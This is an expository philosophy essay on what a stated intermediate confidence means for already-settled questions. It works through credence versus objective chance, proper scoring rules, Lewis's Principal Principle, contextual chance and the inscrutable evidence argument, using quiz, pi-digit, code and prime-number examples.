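# What intermediate confidence means when the answer is already fixed

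## What a 70 per cent confidence on a settled question is, and why it is puzzling

A stated confidence is the number or phrase a speaker uses to report how sure they are of an answer. The familiar examples concern the future, as when a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. But speakers also give such numbers for settled questions, whose answers are already fixed whether or not anyone knows them. Quiz players do this, as do mathematicians discussing unproved conjectures and language models when a user asks how sure they are.

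A quiz player might say that Canberra is the capital of Australia but put her confidence at 70 per cent because Sydney also came to mind. She could resolve her doubt in a minute by checking an atlas.

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the decimal digit of pi in position 10^100. As far as Yuan knows, nobody has the computing power to work it out in a reasonable time. Yuan expects most readers to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Five of the ten are even, so the same reader will put "the digit is even" at about 50 per cent. Yet the digit has one fixed value, and nothing about it is random. Nobody has even proved that pi is normal in base ten, a property that would imply that each digit appears equally often in the long run.

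In the last case, a programmer reads a short function that a colleague wrote to sort lists of whole numbers, tries it on a few lists, and says she is 70 per cent sure that it returns the right output on every valid input. The text of the function and the definition of sorting already determine whether there is a list on which it fails.

In all three cases the claim is either true or false, not partly true, which seems to leave 1 and 0 as the only correct probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) considers a function that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. This function trivially satisfies all the axioms of probability, but the encyclopedia rejects it as an account of what probability is, because a probability must at least be able to take values in between.

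The advice to "say 1 if it is Canberra and 0 if it is not" is also impractical, because only someone who already knows the answer can follow it. The quiz player does not know, but she can use her 70 per cent to decide to take an even-money bet on Canberra, and to look the answer up before she prints it on a map. The programmer might use the function in a weekend project but refuse to put it in a payroll system. The number seems sensible and useful, and the puzzle is what it could be measuring when the fact itself has no degrees.

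### Credence, chance and information

Part of the difficulty is that "probability" has several meanings. The encyclopedia distinguishes three main concepts, and the quiz player's number could in principle express any of them.

A credence is a particular believer's degree of belief, measured between 0 and 1. If the quiz player's credence in Canberra is 0.7, that is a fact about her, and her neighbour's credence may differ. An objective chance is a probability that belongs to the world at a time, whatever anyone believes. The standard example is the probability that a radium atom decays within a given period. The philosopher David Lewis connected the two in 1980 by proposing that a rational believer's initial credences should follow the chances where she knows them. Evidential support is the degree to which a body of evidence favours a claim. It differs from credence because everyone could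 be irrationally certain of a claim that the evidence counts strongly against. It also differs from chance. In the encyclopedia's example, a proposed law of nature looks improbable on present evidence although its objective chance of being true is 1.

Credence and evidential support both depend on a believer's information state, which is the evidence, memory and completed computation available to her at a given moment. Completed computation matters in the case of the digit of pi. If two people know the same definition of pi but only one has finished calculating the digit, they are in different information states and should report different levels of confidence.

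Bayes' rule describes how a credence should move when the information state grows. The philosopher David Corfield gives a small worked case in a comment beneath Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height and the radii of the two circular ends, and is 50 per cent sure of it. A friend then points out that if one sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula is bound to pass this check. A wrong one might pass by luck, and Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1. The rule divides the probability of "correct and passes" by the total probability of "passes":

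0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

Among a hundred such formulas, the fifty correct ones would all pass, and so would ten of the fifty wrong ones. Of the sixty that pass, fifty are correct, or about 83 per cent. This result depends heavily on how often wrong formulas pass. If Corfield had chosen 0.4 instead of 0.1 for the probability that a formula is wrong and still passes, the answer would have been 56 per cent.

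Whether the formula was correct never changed, and the person already knew the area of a flat ring. She learned only that her formula gives the same area. So a credence on a settled question can rise for a good reason while nothing about the question changes, which is some evidence that the number reflects the believer's information.

### What makes a number, or a set of numbers, good

Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and so allow no guaranteed betting loss. Suppose the quiz player has credence 0.7 that the capital is Canberra and 0.4 that it is not. If she treats her credences as fair prices for bets that pay 1, she will pay 0.7 for a bet on Canberra and 0.4 for a bet against it. She spends 1.1 in total and collects 1 whichever bet wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

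Coherence is an undemanding standard in one respect. Credences of 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 against are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99. According to the encyclopedia, someone could be coherent while being certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. In another respect the standard is too demanding. The probability axioms give probability 1 to every logical truth, so anyone who is certain of some axioms must also be certain of everything they imply. The digits of pi follow from ordinary arithmetic, so a credence of 50 per cent that a particular digit is even is strictly incoherent. Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a demand for this sort of uncertainty. The statistician Leonard Savage had raised the same difficulty decades earlier, using the example of a remote digit of pi.

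A speaker is calibrated if, among the answers to which she gives confidence p, a share p are correct. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defines calibration for weather forecasters over a long run of days, but he also cites earlier theoretical work on quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. The definition applies unchanged to settled questions like these, because it only requires that someone eventually check the answers.

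A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless. In Dawid's example, a forecaster gives the long-term frequency of rain as his forecast every day. He will be calibrated, but nobody can use his forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella. He lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a quiz player who says 70 per cent whenever she is right and 60 per cent whenever she is wrong discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated at both numbers.

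### Scoring a stated number

The most common way to grade such numbers began in the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters who knew how they would be graded had a reason to forecast something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that gave them no such reason.

The Brier score in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. A lower score is better. If the quiz player says 0.7 for Canberra, her score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if Canberra is right and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is wrong.

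Now suppose a believer has credence p and considers reporting some number q, which may or may not equal p. By her own lights she will lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Her expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so her report cannot change it. The term (q − p)² is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. She therefore expects to score best by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that the role of such scores, when one person asks another for a probability, is to encourage careful and honest assessment.

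*Absolute loss*, the unsquared distance between the number and the truth, looks just as natural but lacks this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise to prove that, under absolute loss, anyone more than 50 per cent confident minimises their expected loss by reporting 100 per cent. For a credence of 0.7, the two scores compare as follows.

| Number she reports | Brier loss if right | Brier loss if wrong | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute loss |
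|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The derivation does not require the world to be random. Its p is the believer's own credence, and she can take an expectation over "Canberra" and "not Canberra" as easily as over "rain" and "no rain". Dawid makes a related point about forecasts in general, that it is usually better to regard a stated probability as an estimate of the outcome itself, the 1 or the 0, than as an estimate of a "true" probability behind it. Read that way, confidence on a settled question is much less puzzling, because the programmer's 0.7 is her estimate of a quantity that is either 1 or 0, and an estimate can sensibly fall between the values the quantity can take.

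The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the loss she expects even when she reports honestly. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when she is certain. On a settled question she can reduce it only by finding out more, for example by opening the atlas, running more of the calculation, or reading the code again.

The derivation assumes that she cares only about her expected score, which isn't true of a contestant who also wants to look confident on television.

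Published scores use different scales. Brier's original version adds up the squared distances for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice those above. Gneiting and Raftery also reverse the sign, so that higher is better, although *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that most later work treats lower as better. In Brier's own example, a forecaster scored 0.19 on ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Announcing 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42. On the one-number scale that is 0.21, or 0.3 × 0.7, which is the p(1 − p) of the derivation. The forecaster did better because he could tell some of the wet occasions from the dry ones.

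### Why one answer cannot test calibration

Suppose the quiz player opens the atlas and finds that she was right. Her record at 70 per cent confidence is now 100 per cent correct, based on one answer. Had she been wrong, it would have been 0 per cent correct. Nobody who states a number strictly between 0 and 1 can be perfectly calibrated on a single question, so we learn nothing from the mismatch about whether 70 per cent was the correct number. The same difficulty has long been a problem for the view that probabilities are frequencies, because if someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias.

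A single result could refute her stated confidence only if she had said 100 per cent and been wrong, or 0 per cent and been right. Every number in between allows for both outcomes. One correct answer is still weak evidence of how reliable her "70 per cent" answers are, because it is 1.4 times as likely from someone whose "70 per cent" answers are right 70 per cent of the time as from someone whose "70 per cent" answers are right half the time.

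The Brier score does not solve this problem. It can be calculated for a single question, but if Canberra is the right answer, whoever gave it the higher number gets the better score. A player who says 99 per cent on a guess loses 0.0001, while a player who says 70 per cent after carefully weighing her memory loses 0.09. Strict propriety concerns the loss a believer expects before she knows the answer, so it does not guarantee that the better-judged number will score better once the answer is known.

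The test becomes informative slowly, as the number of questions grows. If a calibrated speaker gives a hundred answers at 70 per cent, and her errors are independent, she will get between 61 and 79 right about nineteen times in twenty. With ten answers, seven correct is her most likely result, but a speaker whose true rate is one half will also get exactly seven about 12 per cent of the time. Independence is also doubtful. Dawid reports an argument by an earlier author, Harrison, that assessments of seemingly unrelated facts are still related because the same person makes them, and a habit of overconfidence will affect them all.

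*The calibration question* (1984) goes further and treats calibration as a property of an assessor's entire body of opinion, not of her opinion about any particular event. It also criticises the long-run frequency standard as irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. A reader can accept the first claim without accepting the second. A good record on other questions gives a listener some reason to trust the assessor's next "70 per cent", but it doesn't include the question she is now answering.

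### Four things a listener may want to know

Someone who hears the quiz player's number may ask whether it describes her state of mind, the strength of her evidence, or a chance in the world, if a settled question can have one. This is a question about meaning, so it can't be answered by checking an atlas or a scoring table.

Whether the number is reasonable depends on what information the person has. Someone who has computed nothing and puts "the digit is even" at 70 per cent because he likes even numbers may be reporting his confidence faithfully, but he has no grounds for it, whether or not the digit turns out to be even. Conversely, the programmer's 70 per cent may be reasonable given the lists she tried, even though the function fails on the empty list.

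Calibration, discrimination and average Brier scores measure accuracy over many cases without examining the speaker's thinking. A speaker can do well on them without being able to justify a single answer.

A speaker is sincere when what she says matches what she believes. Neither good calibration nor a correct answer guarantees sincerity. Dawid mentions forecasters who quote numbers that differ from their true assessments to make their calibration look better, and he allows that this may work to a limited extent. If the quiz player feels 95 per cent sure of Canberra but says 70 out of modesty, her report is insincere. Checking an atlas would confirm that Canberra is the capital but would not reveal this.

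## Deciding whether the number can be an objective chance

Someone who says that a radium atom has a 70 per cent chance of decaying within a given period may be describing the atom. On the standard account of objective chance, the quiz player's 70 per cent for Canberra cannot describe the world in this way, and neither can a 50 per cent for a digit of pi. Several philosophers reject parts of that account, and some of their alternatives allow intermediate chances for past events. It is much harder to derive an intermediate chance for the digit from any of these alternatives.

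### The Principal Principle

Lewis gives the standard account in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, which begins with a short questionnaire. Someone will toss a coin at noon, and you are sure that it is fair. Your credence, or degree of belief, that it will land heads should be 50 per cent. If you then learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but remain sure that the chance of heads this time is 50 per cent, your credence should still be 50 per cent. The past tosses are evidence about the next one only because they are evidence about the chance, and you are already sure of the chance. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should now be close to 100 per cent, although you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent.

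Lewis generalises these answers in what he calls the Principal Principle:

C(A|XE) = x

Here A is the claim in question, such as "the coin lands heads at noon". X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. E is any further evidence compatible with X and *admissible* at t. C, a reasonable initial credence function, gives the credences a reasonable believer would have before learning anything. Given X and E, her credence in A should be x.

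Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in an outcome only by changing credence in the outcome's chance. Before noon, the record of 86 heads is admissible, but a reliable prophecy of the result is not. Lewis does not fully define admissibility, but he counts information entirely about the past as admissible, however detailed or hard to discover it would be. He qualifies this with "as a rule" because a past with prophets or time travellers would contain information about the future.

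The principle also covers a believer who is unsure of the chance. In the last question of the questionnaire, you give credence 27 per cent to the chance of heads being 50 per cent, 22 per cent to its being 35 per cent, and 51 per cent to its being 80 per cent. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

None of the three hypotheses puts the chance at 62 per cent. So you are certain that your credence differs from the chance, but 62 per cent is still the right credence.

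### Why past events have chance 1 or 0

For Lewis, a chance depends on a proposition, a time and a possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been. In his example, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent when she enters. By 11:30 she has strayed into a region from which the centre is hard to reach, and her chance has fallen to 26 per cent. At 11:45 she is close to the centre and her chance is 78 per cent. She arrives at 11:49, and from then on it is 100 per cent. The chance also depends on the world because a different labyrinth or a slower walker would give different figures.

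Suppose a friend outside knows that the walker's chance was 42 per cent when she went in, and has had no news since. He has no reason to change his credence at 11:30, or at 11:50, when she is already at the centre. Afterwards he may say that her chance "was 42 per cent". Lewis allows this way of speaking, but takes it to refer to her chance when she went in.

The claim that the chance stays at 100 per cent follows from the Principal Principle and the rule about historical evidence. Take the coin at one minute past noon, lying under a cup where nobody has seen it. Let A be "the coin landed heads at noon", and let X be "the chance of A is now x". Since A is now entirely about the past, A is itself admissible evidence, so we can put it in the place of E. If X and A are compatible, the principle gives

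C(A|XA) = x.

But a believer's credence in A, given that A is true, can only be 1, so x is 1. If the coin landed heads, any hypothesis on which heads now has a chance other than 1 is false. If it landed tails, the same argument gives tails a chance of 1, so heads has a chance of 0.

The derivation does not depend on whether anyone has looked, so the cup makes no difference. It also applies to Canberra. Before Australia's politicians chose a site, there may have been a middling chance that the capital would be somewhere else, but there is none now. Lewis adds "unless undefined" because he does not assume that every proposition has a chance. The chance that Canberra is the capital is therefore either 1 or undefined, so the quiz player's 0.7 cannot be that chance.

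The disputed step treats A as admissible. In *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, Eagle (2012) discusses an objection by the philosopher Carl Hoefer, who thinks that yesterday's toss was a chance event and that its chance of heads is therefore still one half. For Hoefer, the news that the coin landed tails is inadmissible evidence because we learn the outcome directly from it. Lewis would answer that we learn the outcome by learning that the chance of heads is now 0. Eagle concludes that admissibility can't settle the matter, because each side will classify the evidence to suit its view of chance. This seems right, so the derivation, though valid, is unlikely to persuade anyone who starts from Hoefer's position.

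Eagle defends Lewis's conclusion on other grounds. If you know the chance that a coin will land heads, further facts about its history should not change your confidence, and the best explanation is that the chance already reflects every past event causally relevant to the result. Once the coin has landed, the result is itself a past event, so the chance must reflect that too. Hoefer objects that a chance should not vary with the date. Eagle replies that "the chance" is like "the prime minister", which refers to different people at different times although no one person turns into another.

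### The digit of pi

A mathematical claim has a chance of 0 or 1 at every time, unlike the coin, which had a chance of 50 per cent until noon. In Lewis's framework, a credence function spreads a total of 1 over the possible worlds, and the probability of a proposition is the share that falls on worlds where it is true. If digit 10^100 of pi is even, it is even at every possible world, so "the digit is even" has probability 1. Chances come from such a credence function by taking the world's history and its laws of chance as given. This removes some worlds and rescales the rest, but the claim is true at all that remain, so its chance is 1 at every time. If the digit is odd, the chance that it is even is always 0.

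The argument also implies that the believer's *credence* must be 1 or 0, which is the same excessive requirement that coherence places on anyone unsure of a digit. This problem is less serious for the conclusion about chance, because chance is not meant to reflect anybody's ignorance.

Nolan (2016), in *Chance and Necessity*, argues that some necessary truths have middling chances. Suppose that at noon on 2 June 2025 there is an 80 per cent chance of rain in Berlin the next day. Philosophers often use "actually" in a technical sense, in which "actually it rains" is true at every possible world if it rains in ours. So if it does rain, "actually it rains in Berlin on 3 June" is a necessary truth. But an ideal scientist who knew all the laws and everything that had happened up to noon on 2 June would give this sentence a credence of about 0.8, the same as she would give it without "actually".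 If we use the Principal Principle to infer the chance from her credence, a necessary truth then has a chance of 0.8. Nolan accepts this result rather than give up the principle, and he rejects the rule that two propositions have the same chance whenever each necessarily implies the other.

Salmón (2019), in *Impossible Odds*, similarly argues that even an impossible origin can have a positive chance. In one of his cases, a fair wheel of fortune selects one of three sets of planks, and builders make a ship from that set. On Salmón's assumptions, a ship built from one set could not have been built from another that differs by three planks. He holds that someone who sees the finished ship without knowing how the wheel landed can correctly judge that there was a one-in-three chance that it came from a particular set. He also objects that standard probability theory never mentions possible worlds,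 so its axioms alone do not give every necessary truth a probability of 1.

These arguments weaken the general step from "necessary" to "chance 1", but they do not show that the digit has an intermediate chance. In Nolan's case the 0.8 comes from the weather, and in Salmón's the one-third comes from the wheel. No comparable process produced digit 10^100. An ideal scientist could not be waiting to see how the digit turns out, and would be unsure of it only because she had not finished a calculation.

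A question about pi can include a chance process, but the chance then belongs to that process. The first ten decimal digits of pi are 1415926535, and three of them are even. If a fair spinner is about to pick one of these ten positions, it has a 30 per cent chance of picking an even digit. Once it has stopped at the fifth position, where the digit is 9, the chance is 0. Similarly, a language model that draws its answers at random may have some chance of being right the next time a user asks, but that chance does not apply to an answer it has already given.

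### Chance relative to what people could know

The most developed alternative to Lewis's account is in *Chance and Context* (Handfield and Wilson 2013), which starts from a problem about determinism. If the laws of physics are deterministic, then those laws and the complete state of the world before noon already settle how the coin will land. On Lewis's account, the chance of heads is then 1 or 0 even before the toss. Lewis accepted this, but he thought real coin tosses were chancy because air resistance depends partly on random events among molecules. He offered radioactive decay as a substitute for readers who doubted that anyone could be sure a toss had a chance of exactly 50 per cent. Handfield and Wilson think that roulette and poker are games of chance whether or not the laws of physics are deterministic.

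They trace the trouble to Lewis's rule that the past is admissible in unlimited detail, and replace it with an *evidence base* that can vary. The chance of A is the reasonable initial credence in A given the evidence base and the true theory of how chances depend on such evidence. If the evidence base is the whole history of the universe, including the future, every truth has chance 1. If it is the complete past, the chance of A is the same as on Lewis's account. In poker, the evidence base is the cards that the rules allow a player to see. Television broadcasts display each player's chance of winning even though the order of the deck already determines who will win.

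Context determines which evidence counts as *available*, meaning roughly what people could learn by the methods that the speakers take for granted. An honest gambler can therefore truly say that his chance of winning is one half, while a cheat who has seen the deck can truly say that the honest gambler's chance is zero. The two evidence bases do not lead to conflicting advice, because anyone who learns the finer details should follow the chance that takes them into account.

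This leaves room for intermediate chances about the past. Handfield and Wilson describe a football fan who judged before a match that St Kilda had a one-half chance of winning. The match is now over, but he hasn't heard the score. They suspect that ordinary speakers would often still accept "the chance is one half", though they leave this to empirical research. An opponent might reply that the team either won or lost, so its chance is either 1 or 0 and cannot be one half. Handfield and Wilson answer this kind of argument using a coin that has already landed. They say that supposing it landed heads brings the result into the conversation as something people could know, which changes the evidence base halfway through the argument.

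Eagle objects that the rules of poker do not limit what a player could know. A player who cheats by seizing the deck and reading it can find out who will win. The same objection applies to the covered coin, since anyone can lift the cup. The coin has an intermediate chance only in a conversation where the speakers rule out looking.

Canberra is a harder case for the proposal than the football match. A quiz forbids atlases, much as poker forbids looking at hidden cards, so perhaps the atlas doesn't count as available evidence. But the rules allow contestants to use what they remember, and some will remember that Canberra is the capital. People could therefore know the fact within the rules, so its chance is 1. One could avoid this by restricting the evidence base to what this particular player knows. Handfield and Wilson note that their framework permits this, but they suspect that it has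 no special use in explaining what English speakers mean by "chance". The supposed chance would also depend entirely on her information, so "chance" would mean something much closer to a reasonable credence.

Handfield and Wilson agree with Lewis about the digit of pi. They also treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, and they say in a note that necessary truths always count as available. The true answer is therefore part of every evidence base, even for people who could never compute it, so no context gives "the digit is even" a chance of one half.

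### Chancy pasts in physics and in time travel

Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, rejects the rule that past events have a chance of 0 or 1, because some physical theories seem to violate it. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motions of particles, can give the probability that a system had a certain temperature at one o'clock, given its temperatures at noon and at two. That probability is usually between 0 and 1, even when all three times are past. Eagle replies that such probabilities are conditional chances at best, and that not all of them express "the chance" of the event.

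If Meacham is right, the probability of A relative to a partial description K is m(A∩K)/m(K), where m measures the size of a set of possible physical states. Suppose physical states also fix which city is the capital. Some descriptions will then leave open whether it is Canberra and give that claim an intermediate probability. But different descriptions will give different probabilities, and the quiz player's 70 per cent confidence doesn't determine which description to use. A true claim about a digit of pi has probability 1 relative to every description, because a mathematical truth holds in every state in K, which makes A∩K the same set as K.

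Eagle, too, concedes that a past outcome could have an intermediate chance. If someone tossed a fair coin while stepping into a time machine bound for the distant past, the coin would land centuries ago, and it could land either way. He concludes that the rule about the past is true of our world but not necessarily true, because it depends on causes coming before their effects. This exception doesn't help the quiz player, since nothing anyone does now can affect which city was the capital last year. It is irrelevant to the digit of pi, because nothing causes a digit of pi to be even.

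### Three cases with the same credence

Suppose someone is sure that a coin is fair but has not seen it land, and has not calculated the digit of pi.

| Claim | Chance if the whole past is admissible | Chance if only available evidence is admissible | Her reasonable credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin will land heads (11:59) | 50%, if the toss is not deterministic | 50% | 50% |
| The covered coin landed heads (12:01) | 0 or 100% | 50% in a conversation that rules out looking; otherwise 0 or 100% | 50% |
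| Digit 10^100 of pi is even | 0 or 100%, at all times | 0 or 100%, in all contexts | about 50% |

On Lewis's account, the chance of heads changes at noon while her credence stays the same. At 12:01 she knows that the chance is either 1 or 0, and she has no reason to favour either. Her credence is therefore the average of the two, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, by the same rule that gave 62 per cent in the questionnaire. A critic who says the "real" probability is now 1 or 0 may be right about the chance, but that gives her no reason to change her credence. Psychologists have studied whether people bet differently before and after someone rolls a die, but a difference in behaviour would not show that their credence ought to change.

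After noon, a different kind of evidence could change her credence. At 11:59 she could learn every earlier result and the exact weight of the coin, and if she stayed sure that the chance was 50 per cent, her credence should stay at 50 per cent. At 12:01 looking under the cup should change her credence to 0 or 1. The digit is like the covered coin in this respect, except that the evidence comes from a calculation.

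This suggests a test for whether a probability is a credence or a chance. We imagine that the speaker learns more about what is already the case while nothing else changes. If the number should then change, it was a credence. The walker's 26 per cent at 11:30 passes as a chance, because it is 26 per cent whatever her friend outside believes, and telling him about her wrong turnings would change only his estimate.

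The test needs care when a speaker is unsure of a chance. The person who said 62 per cent for heads should move to 80 per cent if she learns before the toss that 80 per cent is the coin's true chance of heads. Her 62 per cent was a credence, although heads also had an objective chance. With Canberra and the digit of pi, the chance is 1 or 0 on nearly every account discussed here, so learning the chance would mean learning the answer. The same is true for the programmer who is 70 per cent sure that her colleague's function sorts every valid list. If she rereads the code and sees that it fails on the empty list, her number should drop to 0, although nobody has edited the function.

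## Saying whose information the number is relative to

If the quiz player's 70 per cent for Canberra is not an objective chance, it depends on somebody's information. A listener has to work out whose information, and how much of it. The number could be any of four credences, which can differ: the one the player actually has, the one all her evidence supports, the one supported by what she can retrieve before her time runs out, or the one the listener should adopt after hearing her.

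### One question, four numbers

Suppose a quizmaster asks a player for the capital of Australia. She thinks it must be either Canberra or Sydney, and her actual credence in Canberra is 70 per cent. She should then be about as sure of Canberra as of drawing a red ball from a bag of seven red balls and three white ones. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, describes a credence as a state of mind with many connections to behaviour and to other attitudes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had defined it more narrowly in 1937, as the rate at which someone would bet, but people do not always bet consistently.

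During the ten seconds she recalls that news reporters say "Canberra" when they mean the Australian government. Suppose she has no other good reason to prefer either city, and that she would be four times as likely to have this memory if Canberra were the capital. By Bayes' rule, her odds on Canberra should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the memory supports a credence of 80 per cent. Her actual credence is lower because Sydney's fame still sways her, although she knows that fame is a poor guide to capitals.

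She also once learned at school that Australia built a new city for its parliament because Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital. She would remember this at once if someone asked her why Canberra exists, but the quizmaster's question does not bring it to mind. Suppose she would be fifty times as likely to have this memory if Canberra were the capital, and that the two memories are independent. The odds are then 4 × 50 = 200 to 1, so all her evidence supports about 99.5 per cent confidence.

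Her teammate knows nothing about Australia, but he has kept a record of her answers, and the capitals she gave at 70 per cent confidence were right about 90 per cent of the time. He should therefore put Canberra at about 90 per cent. The quizmaster, who has the answer on a card, should ignore her number.

| What the number could be | Information behind it | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual credence | Whatever influences her, including Sydney's fame | 70% |
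| The credence supported by what she can retrieve in time | The news reports | 80% |
| The credence supported by all her evidence | The news reports and the school lesson | 99.5% |
| The credence her teammate should adopt | Her answer and her record | 90% |

The number that matters depends on what the listener wants to know. To judge whether she was sincere, he should compare her stated confidence with her actual credence of 70 per cent. To judge whether she reasoned well in the time she had, he should compare it with 80 per cent. If he only has to decide whether the team should submit "Canberra", he can use his own 90 per cent.

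The gap between 80 and 99.5 per cent depends partly on how the quizmaster words the question. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack who cannot name the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. Jack has the same information in both cases, but he can use it only when he is given her name. Elga and Rayo represent this with an *access table*, which lists the information immediately available to him in each situation. The quiz player's table would list only the news reports under "asked for the capital of Australia", but both the news reports and the school lesson under "asked why Canberra exists".

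### The inscrutable evidence argument

According to Titelbaum, most theorists take the number to measure the strength of an attitude, and not to be part of what the person thinks. One reason is that children seem to be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, instead defends the thesis that every credence is fundamentally a thought about evidential probability. If so, two of these readings would always coincide, and being 70 per cent sure of Canberra would just mean thinking that one's evidence makes Canberra 70 per cent probable. This would explain why nobody should be 75 per cent sure of a claim and also 75 per cent sure of its denial, because the two thoughts would contradict each other.

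The inscrutable evidence argument is a common objection to the thesis. The philosopher Jason Konek gave a version of it in 2016, and Lennertz fills in the details. Amy wonders whether the Post Office has delivered her package. She knows that it has if and only if 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. That number was the largest known prime when Lennertz wrote the example, and Amy knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She can multiply and subtract, but she has not done the calculation.

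What Amy knows implies one particular last digit, so she is sure that her evidence either guarantees that the package has arrived or rules it out. She can't tell which, and she has no reason to favour 1 and 3 over 7 and 9, so she gives each possibility half her credence. As with the covered coin, she averages 1 and 0 and is 50 per cent confident that the package has arrived. But she is certain that the evidential probability is not 50 per cent, so her credence can't be the belief that it is.

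The argument is strongest in mathematics. If Amy had an unopened letter from the Post Office that she knew could settle the matter, a defender of the thesis could say that its contents were not part of her evidence until she read them. The defender could even say that the quiz player's school lesson is not part of her evidence, because she cannot retrieve the memory. With the prime, Amy has nothing left to read or remember. She can write out the definition of the number and the rules of arithmetic, and these imply the digit. Under the usual axioms of probability, whatever the evidence implies has probability 1, so a defender who wants a different answer has to change the axioms.

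Finding this digit does not require a computer. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the power ends in 2 and the prime, which is one less, ends in 1. Anyone who can double numbers could have worked this out, but 50 per cent was still a reasonable credence for someone who had not yet noticed the pattern.

### Lennertz's reply

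Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that delivery is 50 per cent probable but does not *believe* it. Accepting a claim in this sense means relying on it in a particular inquiry without being committed to its truth. Someone working out where a water balloon will land can accept Newton's laws while believing that Einstein's theory is the true one. In another example, Zelda keeps recalculating the tip on a restaurant bill and alternates between $45 and $55. Her parking meter is about to run out, so she accepts $50 and tells each of the five diners to add $10, although she is sure it is wrong.

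One way to develop this reply is to say that Amy's acceptance is itself a credence, so that credences are still thoughts about evidential probability but need not be beliefs. It is then hard to explain why credences should be coherent. Suppose Amy accepts both that delivery is 45 per cent probable and that it is 55 per cent probable. Either figure would lead her to ask a neighbour to check the porch. The two figures would lead her to different choices only in some other decision, such as whether to take an even-money bet, so it is unclear why accepting both would be irrational when she expects no such decision.

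Alternatively, one could say that only beliefs count as credences. Amy would then have no credence of 50 per cent and would merely act as if she had one. Lennertz suspects that this may be the better version.

That version has an awkward consequence for settled questions. Almost everyone who thinks about digit 10^100 of pi knows that arithmetic already determines it. If they conclude that the evidential probability of "the digit is even" must be 1 or 0, then none of them has a credence of 50 per cent, even if they say they do and would bet accordingly.

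It is also unclear why Amy should accept 50 per cent and not, say, 20. The obvious reason is that she is no more confident of "1 or 3" than of "7 or 9", but this looks like a degree of confidence she has before she accepts anything. Lennertz could reply that it is only a comparison, not yet a numerical credence. That may be enough to defend the thesis, but it doesn't defend the simple reading of stated confidence, because either way Amy's "50 per cent" does not report how strongly she believes her evidence supports the claim.

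### Access and ignorance

Amy has all the information she needs, so it is unclear what she is uncertain about. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that in such cases people are uncertain about words. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain his view in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. Everyone trivially knows the one proposition that is true in all possible worlds, on this view, but people fail to know that a given sentence expresses it. Philosophers call this *metalinguistic ignorance*.

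In some cases, a person is unsure whether a sentence is true only because they don't know what it means. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he does not know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Someone might also doubt that a dodecahedron has twelve faces only because she does not know what "dodecahedron" means. This kind of ignorance can lower the confidence a person states. Someone who can recite pi perfectly might give only 50 per cent to "the 12th digit of pi is 8", because the 12th digit is 8 if the 3 before the decimal point counts and 9 if it does not.

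Stalnaker recognised that ignorance about words could not be the whole explanation. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth. If she knew everything that follows from what she knows, she would recognise every theorem, and no student can do that.

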